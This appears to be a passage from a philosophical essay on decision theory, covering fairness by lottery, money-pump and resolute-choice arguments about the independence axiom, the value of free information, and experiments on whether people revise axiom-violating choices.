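Segal's *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections* lists two points from Harsanyi's 1975 reply to Diamond. The first is that lotteries don't create equality, because one person still ends up with the good and the other with nothing. This is true, but Diamond claimed that something besides the final allocation matters. The second is that someone who hopes a coin will spare her a hard decision is fooling herself, because she doesn't have to follow the coin. This shows that the toss is fair only if the mother would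 abide by either result, since Ben has no chance if she would overrule the coin when he wins.

Harsanyi's best point is that even if chance does make an allocation fair, we don't need to toss coins, because accidents of birth and life have already distributed advantages at random. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal apply this to a case where one of two men must go to war, and they differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. If society always drafts the green-eyed man, the choice was in effect made at random when the men were conceived.

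Epstein and Segal reply that a toss is better only when society is otherwise indifferent between drafting one man and drafting the other. If nature's draw has already counted as the lottery, society is no longer indifferent, and a second draw would be unfair. They use the same reasoning against Harsanyi. If doctors could exchange organs between people without cost or risk, a utilitarian would have no objection to forcing a randomly chosen stranger to swap kidneys with someone whose kidney had failed, since one person would be ill either way. Epstein and Segal's theory rejects the swap because chance has already settled who is ill.

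The theory doesn't determine which past draws count, as Epstein and Segal note, so the mother has to decide for herself whether Ben's bad luck last week entitles him to better odds today. One plausible condition is that a draw counts only if the rule for using it existed before anyone knew whom it would favour. Drafting the green-eyed man fails this condition if officials adopt the rule after seeing his eye colour.

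### Where to put the fairness

Broome keeps expected utility and puts the fairness in the outcome. If the mother gives Abby the treat without a toss, she treats Ben unfairly, so "Abby gets the treat, and Ben never had a chance" is worse than "Abby gets the treat after a fair toss". Suppose the first has utility 7 and the second 10, and likewise when Ben gets the treat. Then the toss is worth 10 and giving the treat directly to either child is worth 7, so the mother can maximize expected utility and still toss. Once Abby has won, the mother has no reason to toss again, since that would be unfair to Abby. But, as with regret, the axioms require her to rank impossible lotteries. One would give an even chance of "Abby gets the treat, and Ben never had a chance" and otherwise give Ben the treat, which is impossible because Ben would then have had a chance.

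Epstein and Segal leave the outcomes alone and give up independence for society, though each individual still obeys it. They replace it with two other axioms, the first of which contradicts independence. Suppose society is indifferent between two options, but one person strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second. Then society strictly prefers an even toss between them to either option. The second axiom follows from independence but is weaker. Whenever society is indifferent between two options, it is also indifferent between a lottery giving them chances of ⅓ and ⅔ and one with the chances reversed. Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these axioms imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people whom society treats alike, one such function is

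W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are their expected utilities and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. Let the treat have utility 1 and going without have utility 0. If λ = 0.5, giving the treat to Abby scores 0.5 and tossing scores 0.75. As λ approaches 1, W approaches (U₁ + U₂)², which ranks options as Harsanyi's sum does, and the advantage of tossing disappears.

Under the theory, society changes the weight it gives each person after the coin toss. In another of Epstein and Segal's examples, two people share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health. Health is worth 10 to either person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Welfare is the product of their utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and divide the money equally, which gives each person an expected utility of 7. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, for a product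 of 24. If society maximized the original product at that point, it would give the loser all the money, for a product of 10 × 3 = 30. The updated welfare function gives the winner extra weight, so society keeps to the plan.

If both had known that the loser would get all the money, each would have had an expected utility of only 6.5, and both would have voted for the equal split. That is a reason to refuse the loser this consolation, though doing so may seem harsh.

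Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, explains a drawback of this approach. By Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who values equality must give up either respect for unanimous preferences or expected utility for society. Diamond, like Epstein and Segal, keeps the first and gives up the second. As a result, their theory can't distinguish between a toss that gives one child a treat and a toss that gives treats to both children or neither, because each child has an even chance in both cases. A mother who dislikes unequal results will prefer the second toss, and she can do so as an expected-utility maximizer by giving unequal outcomes a lower utility. Expected utility is therefore compatible with concern for equal results but conflicts with concern for equal chances.

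Borah (2019), in *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer*, questions the usual assumption that only society cares about fair procedure. If Ben himself minds being passed over, the mother must count this among his interests, and she needn't add a separate social concern for fairness.

A person can also value the chances themselves, as Stefánsson and Bradley suggest for the Allais choices. The mother can then share the chances equally between the children when she can't share the treat. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if someone values prospects in their own right, and not only for the outcomes they might lead to, how she fares in a series of choices can't prove her irrational. But the mother has to be clear about which chances she values. If she wants the children's chances to be equal now, they stop being equal when the coin lands,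 and she has a reason to toss again. If she wants each child to have had an equal chance, she has no such reason, and her view is then close to Broome's.

### What people do after the draw

Andreoni and colleagues tested these preferences on 702 people at the University of California, San Diego. In each round, 20 lottery tickets determined which of two poor Kenyan families would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets between the families, often unequally, and the subject divided the other ten. About two-thirds of the time, subjects who knew nothing about the draw divided their tickets so that each family had ten in total.

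These were strict preferences. Subjects could raise the prize by giving all their tickets to the family they had treated less favourably, usually the one the computer had favoured. Someone who cares only about which family gets how much, and thinks the families equally deserving, should accept even ten cents more. Subjects refused the extra ten cents in 75 percent of cases and an extra $5 in 47 percent. The extra money would have gone to the families, so subjects were giving up the families' gains for equal chances. The experiment doesn't show how much of their own money they would have given up.

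But most subjects did not behave like Machina's mother after the draw. Suppose the computer gave one family all of its ten tickets, and the subject gave all of hers to the other. She then learns that the winning ticket is one she allocated, so the other family has won. When subjects got an unexpected chance to change their allocation after this news, they most often divided their own tickets five and five. This is equivalent to tossing the coin again, and it gives the family that the computer favoured a 75 percent chance overall. In 44 percent of cases, subjects equalized the overall chances at first and then divided their own tickets equally after the news. In only 17 percent did they equalize the overall chances and keep that allocation after the news.

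To test whether these people were giving in to a temptation they would have liked to resist, Andreoni and colleagues let some subjects give up the chance to revise. Among those who had always switched in earlier rounds, more than half insisted on keeping the chance and 17 percent gave it up. Another group had to specify in advance what to do if one of their tickets won, and 57 percent of their instructions were to divide those tickets equally. Subjects who switched explained both decisions as giving the families an equal chance. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most of them follow a simple rule of treating the families equally whenever they act.

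This is poor evidence for a departure that people would endorse on reflection, because nobody told the subjects that their two decisions together produced a 75 percent chance. Each initial allocation also determined who would get the prize whichever ticket won, so the subjects were giving different answers to the same question. Confusion about combined chances may not fully explain the results, since a simpler task in which subjects divided the prize itself gave similar ones. But subjects might still prefer the first toss and abandon the second once they saw its effect on the overall chances.

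### An easier case than Allais

Expected utility can accommodate the mother more easily than someone who chooses A and D. Explaining the Allais choices by regret requires deciding whether regret over bad luck is a good reason or just a burden. If a pill removed the mother's guilt, she would still have her reason to toss the coin, because without a toss Ben could complain that she gave him no chance. Anyone watching could understand his complaint, and it meets Broome's condition for treating two outcomes as different.

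If the fairness of the toss counts as part of the outcome, "who gets what" no longer describes an outcome completely. A theorist who rejects this has a much harder case to make, because he has to tell the mother that she shouldn't care whether there is a toss, and she already knows that one child will go without either way. If he accepts it, he can't dismiss the Allais chooser merely for describing her outcomes too finely. He has to argue that a guarantee is a worse reason for a choice than fairness is.

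## Choices made in sequence and resolute choice

A theorist who thinks a guarantee is a poor reason for choosing A can try to show that people who choose for that reason do badly by their own standards. The usual method is to give them a series of choices, with new information in between. Savage's 100 tickets are easy to adapt for this.

### One tree and three choosers

Someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 and at first tells you only whether the number is above 11. If it is, you get $1 million. If not, you choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the million amounts to choosing A, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing B. Decision theorists draw such a problem as a tree, with a branch for each choice and each result of chance. In a companion tree, tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing and everything else is the same, so the two plans amount to C and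 D.

Suppose the person choosing squares probabilities and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million, as in Buchak's example. The table gives the value she places on each plan before the draw, and on each option once she knows that the ticket is between 1 and 11 and considers only what can still happen.

| Tree and time | Take the million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| A/B tree, before the draw | 1 | 0.9901 |
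| A/B tree, at the choice point | 1 | 1.65 |
| C/D tree, before the draw | 0.0121 | 0.02 |
| C/D tree, at the choice point | 1 | 1.65 |

In the A/B tree, she at first wants to take the million and later wants to gamble, although nothing has happened that she didn't foresee. Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent, meaning her later preferences conflict with her earlier plan.

A naive chooser doesn't ask whether she will still like her plan when the time comes. She intends to take the million, changes her mind and gambles, so she ends up with B, which she ranked below A. If she starts with B, a trader can charge her a small fee to exchange it for A. If the ticket is between 1 and 11, she will then exchange her million for the gamble, so she has B again but has lost the fee.

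A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would gamble. The tree is therefore worth only 0.9901 units of utility to her, and she will give up as much as 0.0099 units to have the gamble removed. If her utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, that is $9,900. Suppose she pays $5,000. Whichever ticket comes up, she then gets $995,000, when she could have had $1 million by paying nothing and turning down the gamble.

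A resolute chooser plans to take the million and then takes it. She gets A without paying anything, but if only the remaining chances count, she turns down an option worth 1.65 for one worth 1.

The three also differ about free information. Suppose someone offers to tell the chooser which group the ticket belongs to before she picks A or B. The sophisticated chooser refuses, because she can have A if she picks now but will end up with B if she listens. She would even pay not to hear. The naive chooser listens, expecting to pick A anyway, but then picks B if the ticket is between 1 and 11. The resolute chooser can listen safely because she will pick A whatever she hears.

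Buchak's agent has no trouble with the C/D tree, where she wants to gamble both before and after the draw. But anyone who makes the Allais choices will be tempted to abandon her plan in at least one of the trees, since her plans differ but the remaining choice is the same in both. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* describes Frieda, who would rather take the million at the choice point. She has no trouble with the A/B tree, but in the C/D tree she would pay at the start to commit herself to gambling. Someone whose risk function is the average of p and p² behaves like Frieda if $5 million is worth 1.13 times as much to her as $1 million.

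### Hammond's premises

The best-known argument that this behaviour is irrational comes from Hammond's 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. He considers a rule that picks out the acceptable options at every choice point of every tree, and makes three main assumptions about it:

1. Consequentialism: only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however different their shapes.
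2. Consistency: the options acceptable at a choice point are the ones that would be acceptable if the tree began there.
3. Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that anyone could build from the consequences, and it always finds at least one option acceptable.

Consistency requires the rule to prescribe the same choice at the choice point in the A/B tree as in the C/D tree. Consequentialism requires those choices to match the ones it prescribes when she chooses between the lotteries directly. So she must pick A and C, or B and D. Since the rule covers every tree, the same reasoning rules out every violation of independence. Hammond then derives expected utility by adding continuity, which prevents a tiny change in the odds from suddenly making an acceptable option unacceptable.

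Hammond kept the crucial assumption in his 2022 version. He lets a person revise her plans as she moves through a decision tree and notes that her original plans will typically be inconsistent with her later ones. This doesn't worry him because he treats anyone who reaches a choice point as facing a new tree.

According to *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, no single view of a person's ends supports both consequentialism and consistency. If her aim at any moment is to get the best lottery still open to her, she should treat the remaining tree as a fresh problem, but she has no reason to care that she would have planned something else at the start. If her aim is to do well by her ranking of the lotteries that were open at the start, she should stick to the plan and reject consistency. An expected-utility maximizer satisfies both assumptions automatically, but anyone else needs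 a reason to accept them together. This seems a sound objection to Hammond, though it doesn't help Frieda if she has paid for something she could have had for free, since anyone who wants money has a reason to avoid that.

### Gustafsson's money pumps

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) builds a case on such payments. As he uses the term, a money pump must work on someone who knows the whole series of offers in advance. Jacob refused Joyce's first bookie because, unlike the person who set up the offers, he didn't know about the second, so he isn't the victim of a money pump.

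Applied to the A/B tree, Gustafsson's pump against independence works as follows. The agent starts with a certain million. A trader offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses and the ticket is between 1 and 11, he will offer her the gamble in exchange for her million. She foresees that she would accept, so she pays the fee, although she could have kept the million for nothing by refusing both offers. The argument that her preferences are irrational has six premises:

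1. She predicts her own later choices and takes them into account, at least at points she can reach without having chosen irrationally.
2. If she prefers one lottery to another, there is some fee, perhaps a tiny one, that she would pay to get it.
3. It is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free when you know all the offers in advance.
4. Separability: whether an option is rational at a choice point doesn't depend on branches of the tree that she can no longer reach.
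5. Someone could face these offers.
6. If a set of preferences would force a person to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational in every situation.

Gustafsson designed the pump so that she pays at the first step and the offers then stop. He therefore needn't assume that she would trust herself to choose well after making a mistake, an assumption that critics of similar arguments often question. Under the sixth premise, it doesn't matter whether she ever meets such a trader, because her willingness to pay is supposed to reveal a flaw she already has. The argument therefore supports the ideal version of the convergence claim. The pressure version also requires that people actually make such offers, which they rarely do to one another and may or may not do to AI systems.

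A second money pump uses the Allais choices directly. The agent gets C if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. After the toss, she would pay a little to exchange C for D or B for A.

| Package | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on heads, B on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| D on heads, A on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The exchanges leave her chances as they were, so she has paid for nothing. If she foresees this, she will pay a smaller fee at the start to avoid the offers. She can be exploited in the same way in Ellsberg's case if she holds the unknown pair from Raiffa's coin toss and, once the coin has landed, pays to exchange her bet for its counterpart in the known pair. The argument also requires that she prefer one package to another that offers the same chances of slightly worse outcomes, as Buchak's agent does. Someone who rejects reduction, and so cares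 which side of the coin wins, need not consider the two packages in Ellsberg's case equally good.

In an earlier paper, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson pointed out that some versions of independence are easier to defend than others. The easiest to defend is that if you prefer X to Y, you don't prefer a mixture containing Y to the same mixture with X in place of Y. That is too weak to yield expected utility. The version he needs requires you to prefer the mixture containing X, and his argument for it also relies on completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle. His only argument for continuity is one he calls almost a money pump. The case against the Allais choices is therefore stronger than the case for expected utility theory as a whole.

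The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld replies that the sophisticated chooser does nothing wrong. On his view, she can't refuse to pay and then keep the million, because she knows that she would gamble. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given her preferences, but he thinks those preferences are irrational because they alone put the better plan out of reach. Gustafsson's answer is convincing if separability is true, because then only her own attitude to risk prevents her from keeping the million without paying.

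### Machina and the risks already run

Machina rejects separability. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his complaint that such arguments assume "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". On his view, a person who reaches the choice point in the A/B tree should still count the 89% chance she had of drawing a ticket between 12 and 100. A risk that she has run is, in Machina's words, "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it is still relevant. She therefore compares a plan worth 1 with a plan worth 0.9901, and takes the million because she wants to. She won't pay to have the gamble removed. Nor will she pay to exchange B for A in the coin-toss version, since she valued both packages equally at the start.

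This answer avoids all of these losses. It also makes the comparison with the mother who tosses a coin for a treat more than an analogy, because she takes into account the chance that Ben has already had. But the money pump arguments don't quite assume their conclusion. The sophisticated chooser accepts separability and rejects independence, so Gustafsson needs his other premises to derive independence from separability.

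Machina's answer also fits badly with the reply to Savage that tickets 12 to 100 matter *before* the draw because they might still complete a guarantee. At the choice point they no longer can, so someone who gives that reply has no obvious reason to keep counting them.

Machina's agent must also consider more of her past than most people do. Suppose two people each have $1 million and can exchange it for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the ticket drawn had been between 12 and 100, the first would have won $1 million and the second nothing. Their money, odds and attitude to risk are the same, but under Machina's approach it can be right for the first to keep her million and for the second to gamble. The approach also needs a rule for where the decision tree starts, because if a risk the agent ran a minute ago matters, so might the ones she ran last year, and few people could list them.

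Hammond answers that anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of its consequences. If past risks matter, "a million after running this risk" is a different outcome from "a million". Someone who describes outcomes this way can often avoid the money pump, because the two decision trees no longer offer the same choice. Gustafsson therefore needs a rule for when outcomes may count as different, and he adopts one very like Broome's. He then argues that rationality requires people not to care about opportunities that are already lost, just as they shouldn't care about sunk costs. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. The argument therefore depends on a judgement about what it makes sense to care about, as well as on a dislike of wasting money. That judgement is plausible when only money is at stake, but much less so when the lost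 opportunity was a child's chance of a treat.

### McClennen's resolute chooser

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The resolute chooser adopts the plan she likes best at the start and carries it out, even if she would choose differently on reaching the same point without a plan. McClennen's strongest evidence is that she gets the full million on every ticket, while the sophisticated chooser, with the same utilities and the same attitude to risk, gets $995,000. It would be odd if rationality required people to do worse on every ticket than they could by keeping to a plan.

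Gustafsson asks how she manages to turn down the gamble. She may still prefer it and be acting against her preference. He thinks this is plainly irrational, because her preferences are supposed to take in everything she cares about, including risk. Or adopting the plan may have changed her preference, so that she now prefers the million. But if she had to acquire new preferences to escape the loss, something was wrong with the old ones, and "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He also objects that changing her preferences is an extra option that the original tree didn't contain. Someone who adds it to the tree can also attach a price to it, and if the price is high enough she is no better off.

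A resolute chooser might instead say that she can no longer break the plan once she has adopted it. Gustafsson answers that people plainly can break their plans. If the resolute chooser does have a way to bind herself to the plan, that is again an extra option, which is what the sophisticated chooser was paying for.

A resolute chooser has a familiar defence for acting against her present preference. At the choice point, she can reason that her plan gave her a better prospect than she would have had without it, since an agent who couldn't keep to plans would have faced a prospect worth 0.9901. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to carry it out. She would now be giving up a gamble worth 1.65 to her, and what she would have faced at the start doesn't matter.

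*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* has a better defence. Its example is a Cookie Monster who cares only about how many cookies he eats, and who can keep 40 cookies or toss a coin for 100. Either choice seems a reasonable way to pursue cookies. If people's ends are only the outcomes they want, a preference between two lotteries isn't a further end that they must serve. Frieda can therefore turn down the million, though she would rather take it, without failing to pursue what she wants, and Buchak's agent can likewise turn down the gamble. This differs from resisting temptation, where a person's preferences between the outcomes themselves have changed, because Frieda always wants more money.

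The defence works, but it gives the resolute chooser less than McClennen wanted. If her preference for the gamble at the choice point doesn't bind her, neither does her earlier preference for A over B. As the paper acknowledges, she could avoid the sure loss just as well by keeping the fee and then gambling. The paper shows that people with Allais preferences can avoid a sure loss without adopting expected utility, but it doesn't give them a reason to stand by their original plan.

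Gustafsson's other objection, that a resolute chooser has given up her old preferences, doesn't work against Machina's agent. She preferred the whole of A to the whole of B at the start, and she still does at the choice point. To claim that her preference has changed, Gustafsson must assume that her real preference at that point ignores the other tickets, which is the separability principle again.

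Buchak sometimes writes as if her agents were resolute, as when she told Joyce that Jacob would form the best plan and execute it. Jacob needs no resolve to do this, because he is happy to sell the ticket once he owns it. In the A/B tree, however, executing the best plan means turning down something worth 1.65 for something worth 1. Buchak would therefore have to side with McClennen or Machina, or accept that her agent sometimes pays to remove an option.

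### The value of free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximizer never does worse, on her own estimate, by getting free information before she decides. If she decides now, she picks the act with the highest average utility over everything she might learn. If she learns first, she can pick the best act for each thing she might learn. For any act a,

P(E₁) × EU(a given E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × EU(a given Eₙ) ≤ P(E₁) × (best EU given E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × (best EU given Eₙ)

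where E₁ to Eₙ are the things she might learn. Each term on the left is at most as large as the matching term on the right. The two sides are equal only if the act she would have picked anyway is among the best whatever she learns. The proof assumes that the information is free, that getting it doesn't affect the outcomes, and that she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act.

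The walker from the first section carries her umbrella (utility 5) because the chance of rain is 0.6 and leaving it at home gives her 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. If she can first hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains, she will take the umbrella when it predicts rain and leave it when it predicts a dry day. Her expected utility then rises from 5 to 0.56 × 5 + 0.32 × 10 = 6.

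Now suppose she squares probabilities. After a forecast of a dry day, the chance that it stays dry is 0.32/0.44 = 0.73, so leaving the umbrella is worth 0.73² × 10, or about 5.3, and she leaves it. But before she hears the forecast, acting on it is worth 0.88² × 5 + 0.32² × 5, or about 4.4, which is less than the 5 she can have by taking the umbrella now. So she refuses a free forecast that is usually right. She would accept a perfect one, which is worth 5 + 0.4² × 5 = 5.8.

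Buchak defended this kind of refusal in a 2010 article on gathering evidence. She argued that looking for more evidence is sometimes the wrong choice, because the possible gains may not make up for the risk of being misled. In the example, listening gives the walker a 32% chance of gaining 5 by rightly leaving her umbrella at home, and a 12% chance of losing 5 by wrongly leaving it. Someone who gives more weight to bad results can reasonably decide that listening isn't worth it. Good's theorem doesn't refute this, because its proof assumes that a plan is worth the average of its values given each thing she might learn, and Buchak denies that a risk-averse person must value plans that way.

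However, the walker could listen to the forecast and take the umbrella anyway, which would be worth the same 5. She refuses to listen only because she expects to act on the forecast in a way that she now thinks too risky, so she has the same problem as the sophisticated chooser who pays to lose an option. A resolute chooser never has a reason to refuse free information, since she can always plan to ignore it. But a resolute walker who hears that the day will probably be dry has to carry the umbrella even though she would then rather leave it behind. Buchak's defence succeeds only if it is reasonable to treat your own future reactions as one of the risks you face. People do this when they avoid checking their investments every day, and it seems sensible if they tend to panic. It is harder to defend in the walker's case, since her later reaction comes from the same attitude to risk that she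 endorses now.

Ambiguity-averse people have a similar problem. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, the maxmin agent switched from black to red on learning that the ball wasn't yellow. If she is offered a choice between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow, and learns whether the ball is yellow before choosing, she ends up with red-or-yellow, which she valued beforehand at only 1/3, instead of black-or-yellow, which she valued at 2/3. She would give up as much as a third of the prize's utility not to be told.

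In some cases every possible message makes her worse off. Suppose she holds a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, which is worth 1/2 to her. A ball is also drawn from the urn that holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Someone offers to tell her whether the results "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, her bet wins exactly when the ball is red, and if they don't, it wins exactly when the ball is black. Either way, her chance of winning could now be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth 0 to her. Statisticians call this widening of the range dilation. It is less absurd than it looks, because either message turns a bet on the coin into a bet on the urn. But she knows this before she hears the message, and she could keep the original value of the bet only by refusing to listen or by ignoring what she hears.

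She can also remove the conflict by widening her set of probabilities in advance. In the three-colour urn, this means combining every chance of yellow she considers possible with every chance of red she would consider possible after learning that the ball isn't yellow. One combination has only red balls, so black-or-yellow is worth 0, while red-or-yellow is worth 1/3. She then prefers red-or-yellow whether or not she learns anything, and no longer has a reason to avoid the information. But she has to treat an urn of 90 red balls as possible when she knows that only 30 are red, and she no longer makes Ellsberg's choices.

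## Experiments that ask people to reconsider their choices

Since the late 1960s, experimenters have studied whether arguments about the axioms persuade people. As happened to Savage, a person breaks an axiom, learns which one, and chooses again. This is close to Gilboa's test of whether someone still stands by a choice after seeing it analysed. The experimenters have mostly used Savage's argument or a plain statement of the axiom. Theorists use money pumps to persuade people with Allais or Ellsberg preferences that they are mistaken, but the recent experiments did not confront anyone with one.

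### The first attempts

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) describes the early work. In a 1968 study, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people problems that tend to produce violations of expected utility, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites his results as a sign that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. But people may change their answers out of embarrassment when an expert tells them they have broken a rule of rational choice. In 1974, Moskowitz used problems like Allais's and Morlat's and gave subjects arguments for and against obeying independence.

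Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's experiment, also from 1974, was far more influential. They gave 29 people versions of the Allais and Ellsberg problems, then showed each person a written argument for the opposite answer and asked again. Few people changed their minds, and violating the sure-thing principle remained the most common response. Many researchers concluded that the violations reflect stable preferences. But the choices were hypothetical, and with only 29 subjects, a few different answers would have changed the result.

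In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked people to rate their agreement with various rules from zero to ten. They stated the rules in words, without tying them to particular choices, and didn't ask people to compare their ratings with their own decisions. So a person could give independence a nine and violate it a few minutes later without noticing the conflict.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball surveyed people about investing for retirement in a study first circulated in 2019. Participants answered the same question in several forms, for example as a simple lottery and as a lottery over lotteries. The researchers then showed them where their answers differed and let them reconsider over several rounds. On average, the answers moved towards what the independence axiom implies. But participants never saw the axiom itself, so they may have revised their choices only because they disliked giving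 two answers to what now looked like one question.

### Choosing the rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge an axiom before they knew they had broken it. They define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she understood the axiom and what her choices implied. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, earned about $14 each, including $7 for turning up.

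In the first stage each subject decided whether to let a rule determine a choice for her or to make it herself. A diagram showed the rule with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30. Suppose she selected independence and a dice roll later picked that decision for payment. If she then took $10 for certain over an 80% chance of $15, the rule would give her a 25% chance of $10 rather than a 20% chance of $15. If she had not selected independence, she would make the second choice herself. Anyone who expected to want an exception therefore had a reason to turn the rule down.

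There were six rules:

- Independence and transitivity, as defined in the first section.
- First-order stochastic dominance: choose a lottery that dominates the alternative.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, swapping that part for another common part leaves the preference unchanged.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you choose a lottery from a set of three, you also choose it when one of the other two is missing.
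- Consistency: if the same pair of lotteries comes up again, you choose the same one.

The Allais choices break branch independence most directly, because the two pairs differ only in the 89% part that the options within each pair share.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered subjects the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who chooses X over Y and Y over Z must choose Z over X. Someone who selects rules to please the experimenter or save effort should select the opposites too. Subjects selected the six rules 82 to 90 percent of the time and their opposites 5 to 15 percent of the time.

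In the second stage, subjects made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck picked because earlier experiments had found violations in similar problems. Subjects who had selected a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the third stage the computer showed each subject every conflict between a rule she had selected and her own lottery choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing, and any of her original or revised decisions might count for payment. There were 468 conflicts with the genuine rules. Subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of them, dropped the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict in place in 37 percent. In the other 3 percent they did both or made changes that still broke the rule. When subjects resolved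 a conflict, they kept the rule nearly four times out of five.

The results varied widely between rules. The last column of the table shows how often subjects who had selected the opposite rule changed their lottery choices to fit it.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
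| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |

### Independence alone

In the laboratory, 83 percent of subjects selected the independence axiom, and three-quarters of them then violated it at least once. They most often left the conflict unresolved, doing so in 47 percent of conflicts. They changed their lottery choices in 34 percent and dropped the axiom in 16 percent, so when they did resolve a conflict, they sided with the axiom about twice as often as with their own choices.

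Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that people often left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. Subjects left 31 percent of the first conflicts they saw for a given rule and 40 percent of the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where deciding for oneself cost $1, the share rose from 33 to 65 percent. Fatigue must explain some of the unresolved conflicts, but it can't easily explain why people left 47 percent of conflicts with independence and only 13 percent of conflicts with consistency, since the conflicts came up in random order. Some subjects may not have understood the explanation. Others may have thought independence was a good rule in general but still wanted an exception, which Gilboa and colleagues regard as sensible. These subjects would have endorsed their departure on reflection, but their answers look the same as those of subjects who were bored.

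To test independence on more people, Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 college-educated Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They simplified the third stage by asking subjects directly whether they wanted to keep the rule and whether they wanted the lottery choices it would make. Seventy-five percent selected independence and 25 percent selected its opposite. In 471 conflicts between independence and lottery choices, subjects changed their choices in 31 percent of cases, dropped independence in 24 percent and left the conflict in place in 40 percent. The figures for conflicts with the opposite rule were 31, 22 and 41 percent.

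Online, people who had selected a rule designed to be absurd changed their lottery choices to follow it just as often as people who had selected independence. This is a serious problem for the view that people who violate independence are correcting a mistake when they change their choices. A defender of the axiom can reply that the opposite of independence isn't absurd in every case. If you take the certain $10 in the example above, the opposite rule requires you to take the 20% chance of $15, which is the common-ratio pattern that Allais thought reasonable. Some people who followed the opposite rule may therefore have liked the choices it led to. But this reply doesn't restore the evidence for independence, because it implies that some people were content to violate the axiom.

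The online subjects also answered ten puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Those who scored below average changed their lottery choices in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the independence axiom in 17 percent. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27 percent and dropped the axiom in 30 percent. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's statistical model, each additional puzzle solved lowered the odds of changing lottery choices, as opposed to dropping the axiom, by about 13 percent. People who dropped the axiom also took longer to make their first click, 41 seconds against 28 for those who changed their choices.

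These results should surprise anyone who expects more reflective people to move towards expected utility. They are only correlations, though, and Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the timing differently. They suggest that people who decide quickly have stronger preferences, and that the slower ones were nearly indifferent or confused. They also suggest that some people use an axiom to help them make difficult choices. One participant reported that the lottery choices that conflicted with the axiom were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and switched them all. Someone like that uses the axiom to settle a hard choice and has no considered preference to give up.

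### Arguing with people again

In a study published in 2024, two economists at the University of Osnabrück returned to Slovic and Tversky's method. Their 147 subjects took part in online meetings during the pandemic and earned €13.05 on average, including €5 for participating. Two of the 30 choices between lotteries were of the Allais type, with prizes allocated to 100 numbered tickets. In both, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery the subject chose.

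After the 30 choices, the computer showed each subject her answers to those two problems, with an argument against them. If she had violated the sure-thing principle, she read Savage's case for obeying it, and if she had obeyed it, she read Allais's case for violating it. She also read that there were no right answers and that she didn't have to do as the economists suggested. She then made both choices again, knowing that either might determine her payment.

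| First choices | Argument shown | Then obeyed the principle | Then made the Allais choices | Then made the reverse choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the principle (87 people) | Allais's | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Violated it (60 people) | Savage's | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| Everyone (147 people) | | 86 | 50 | 11 |

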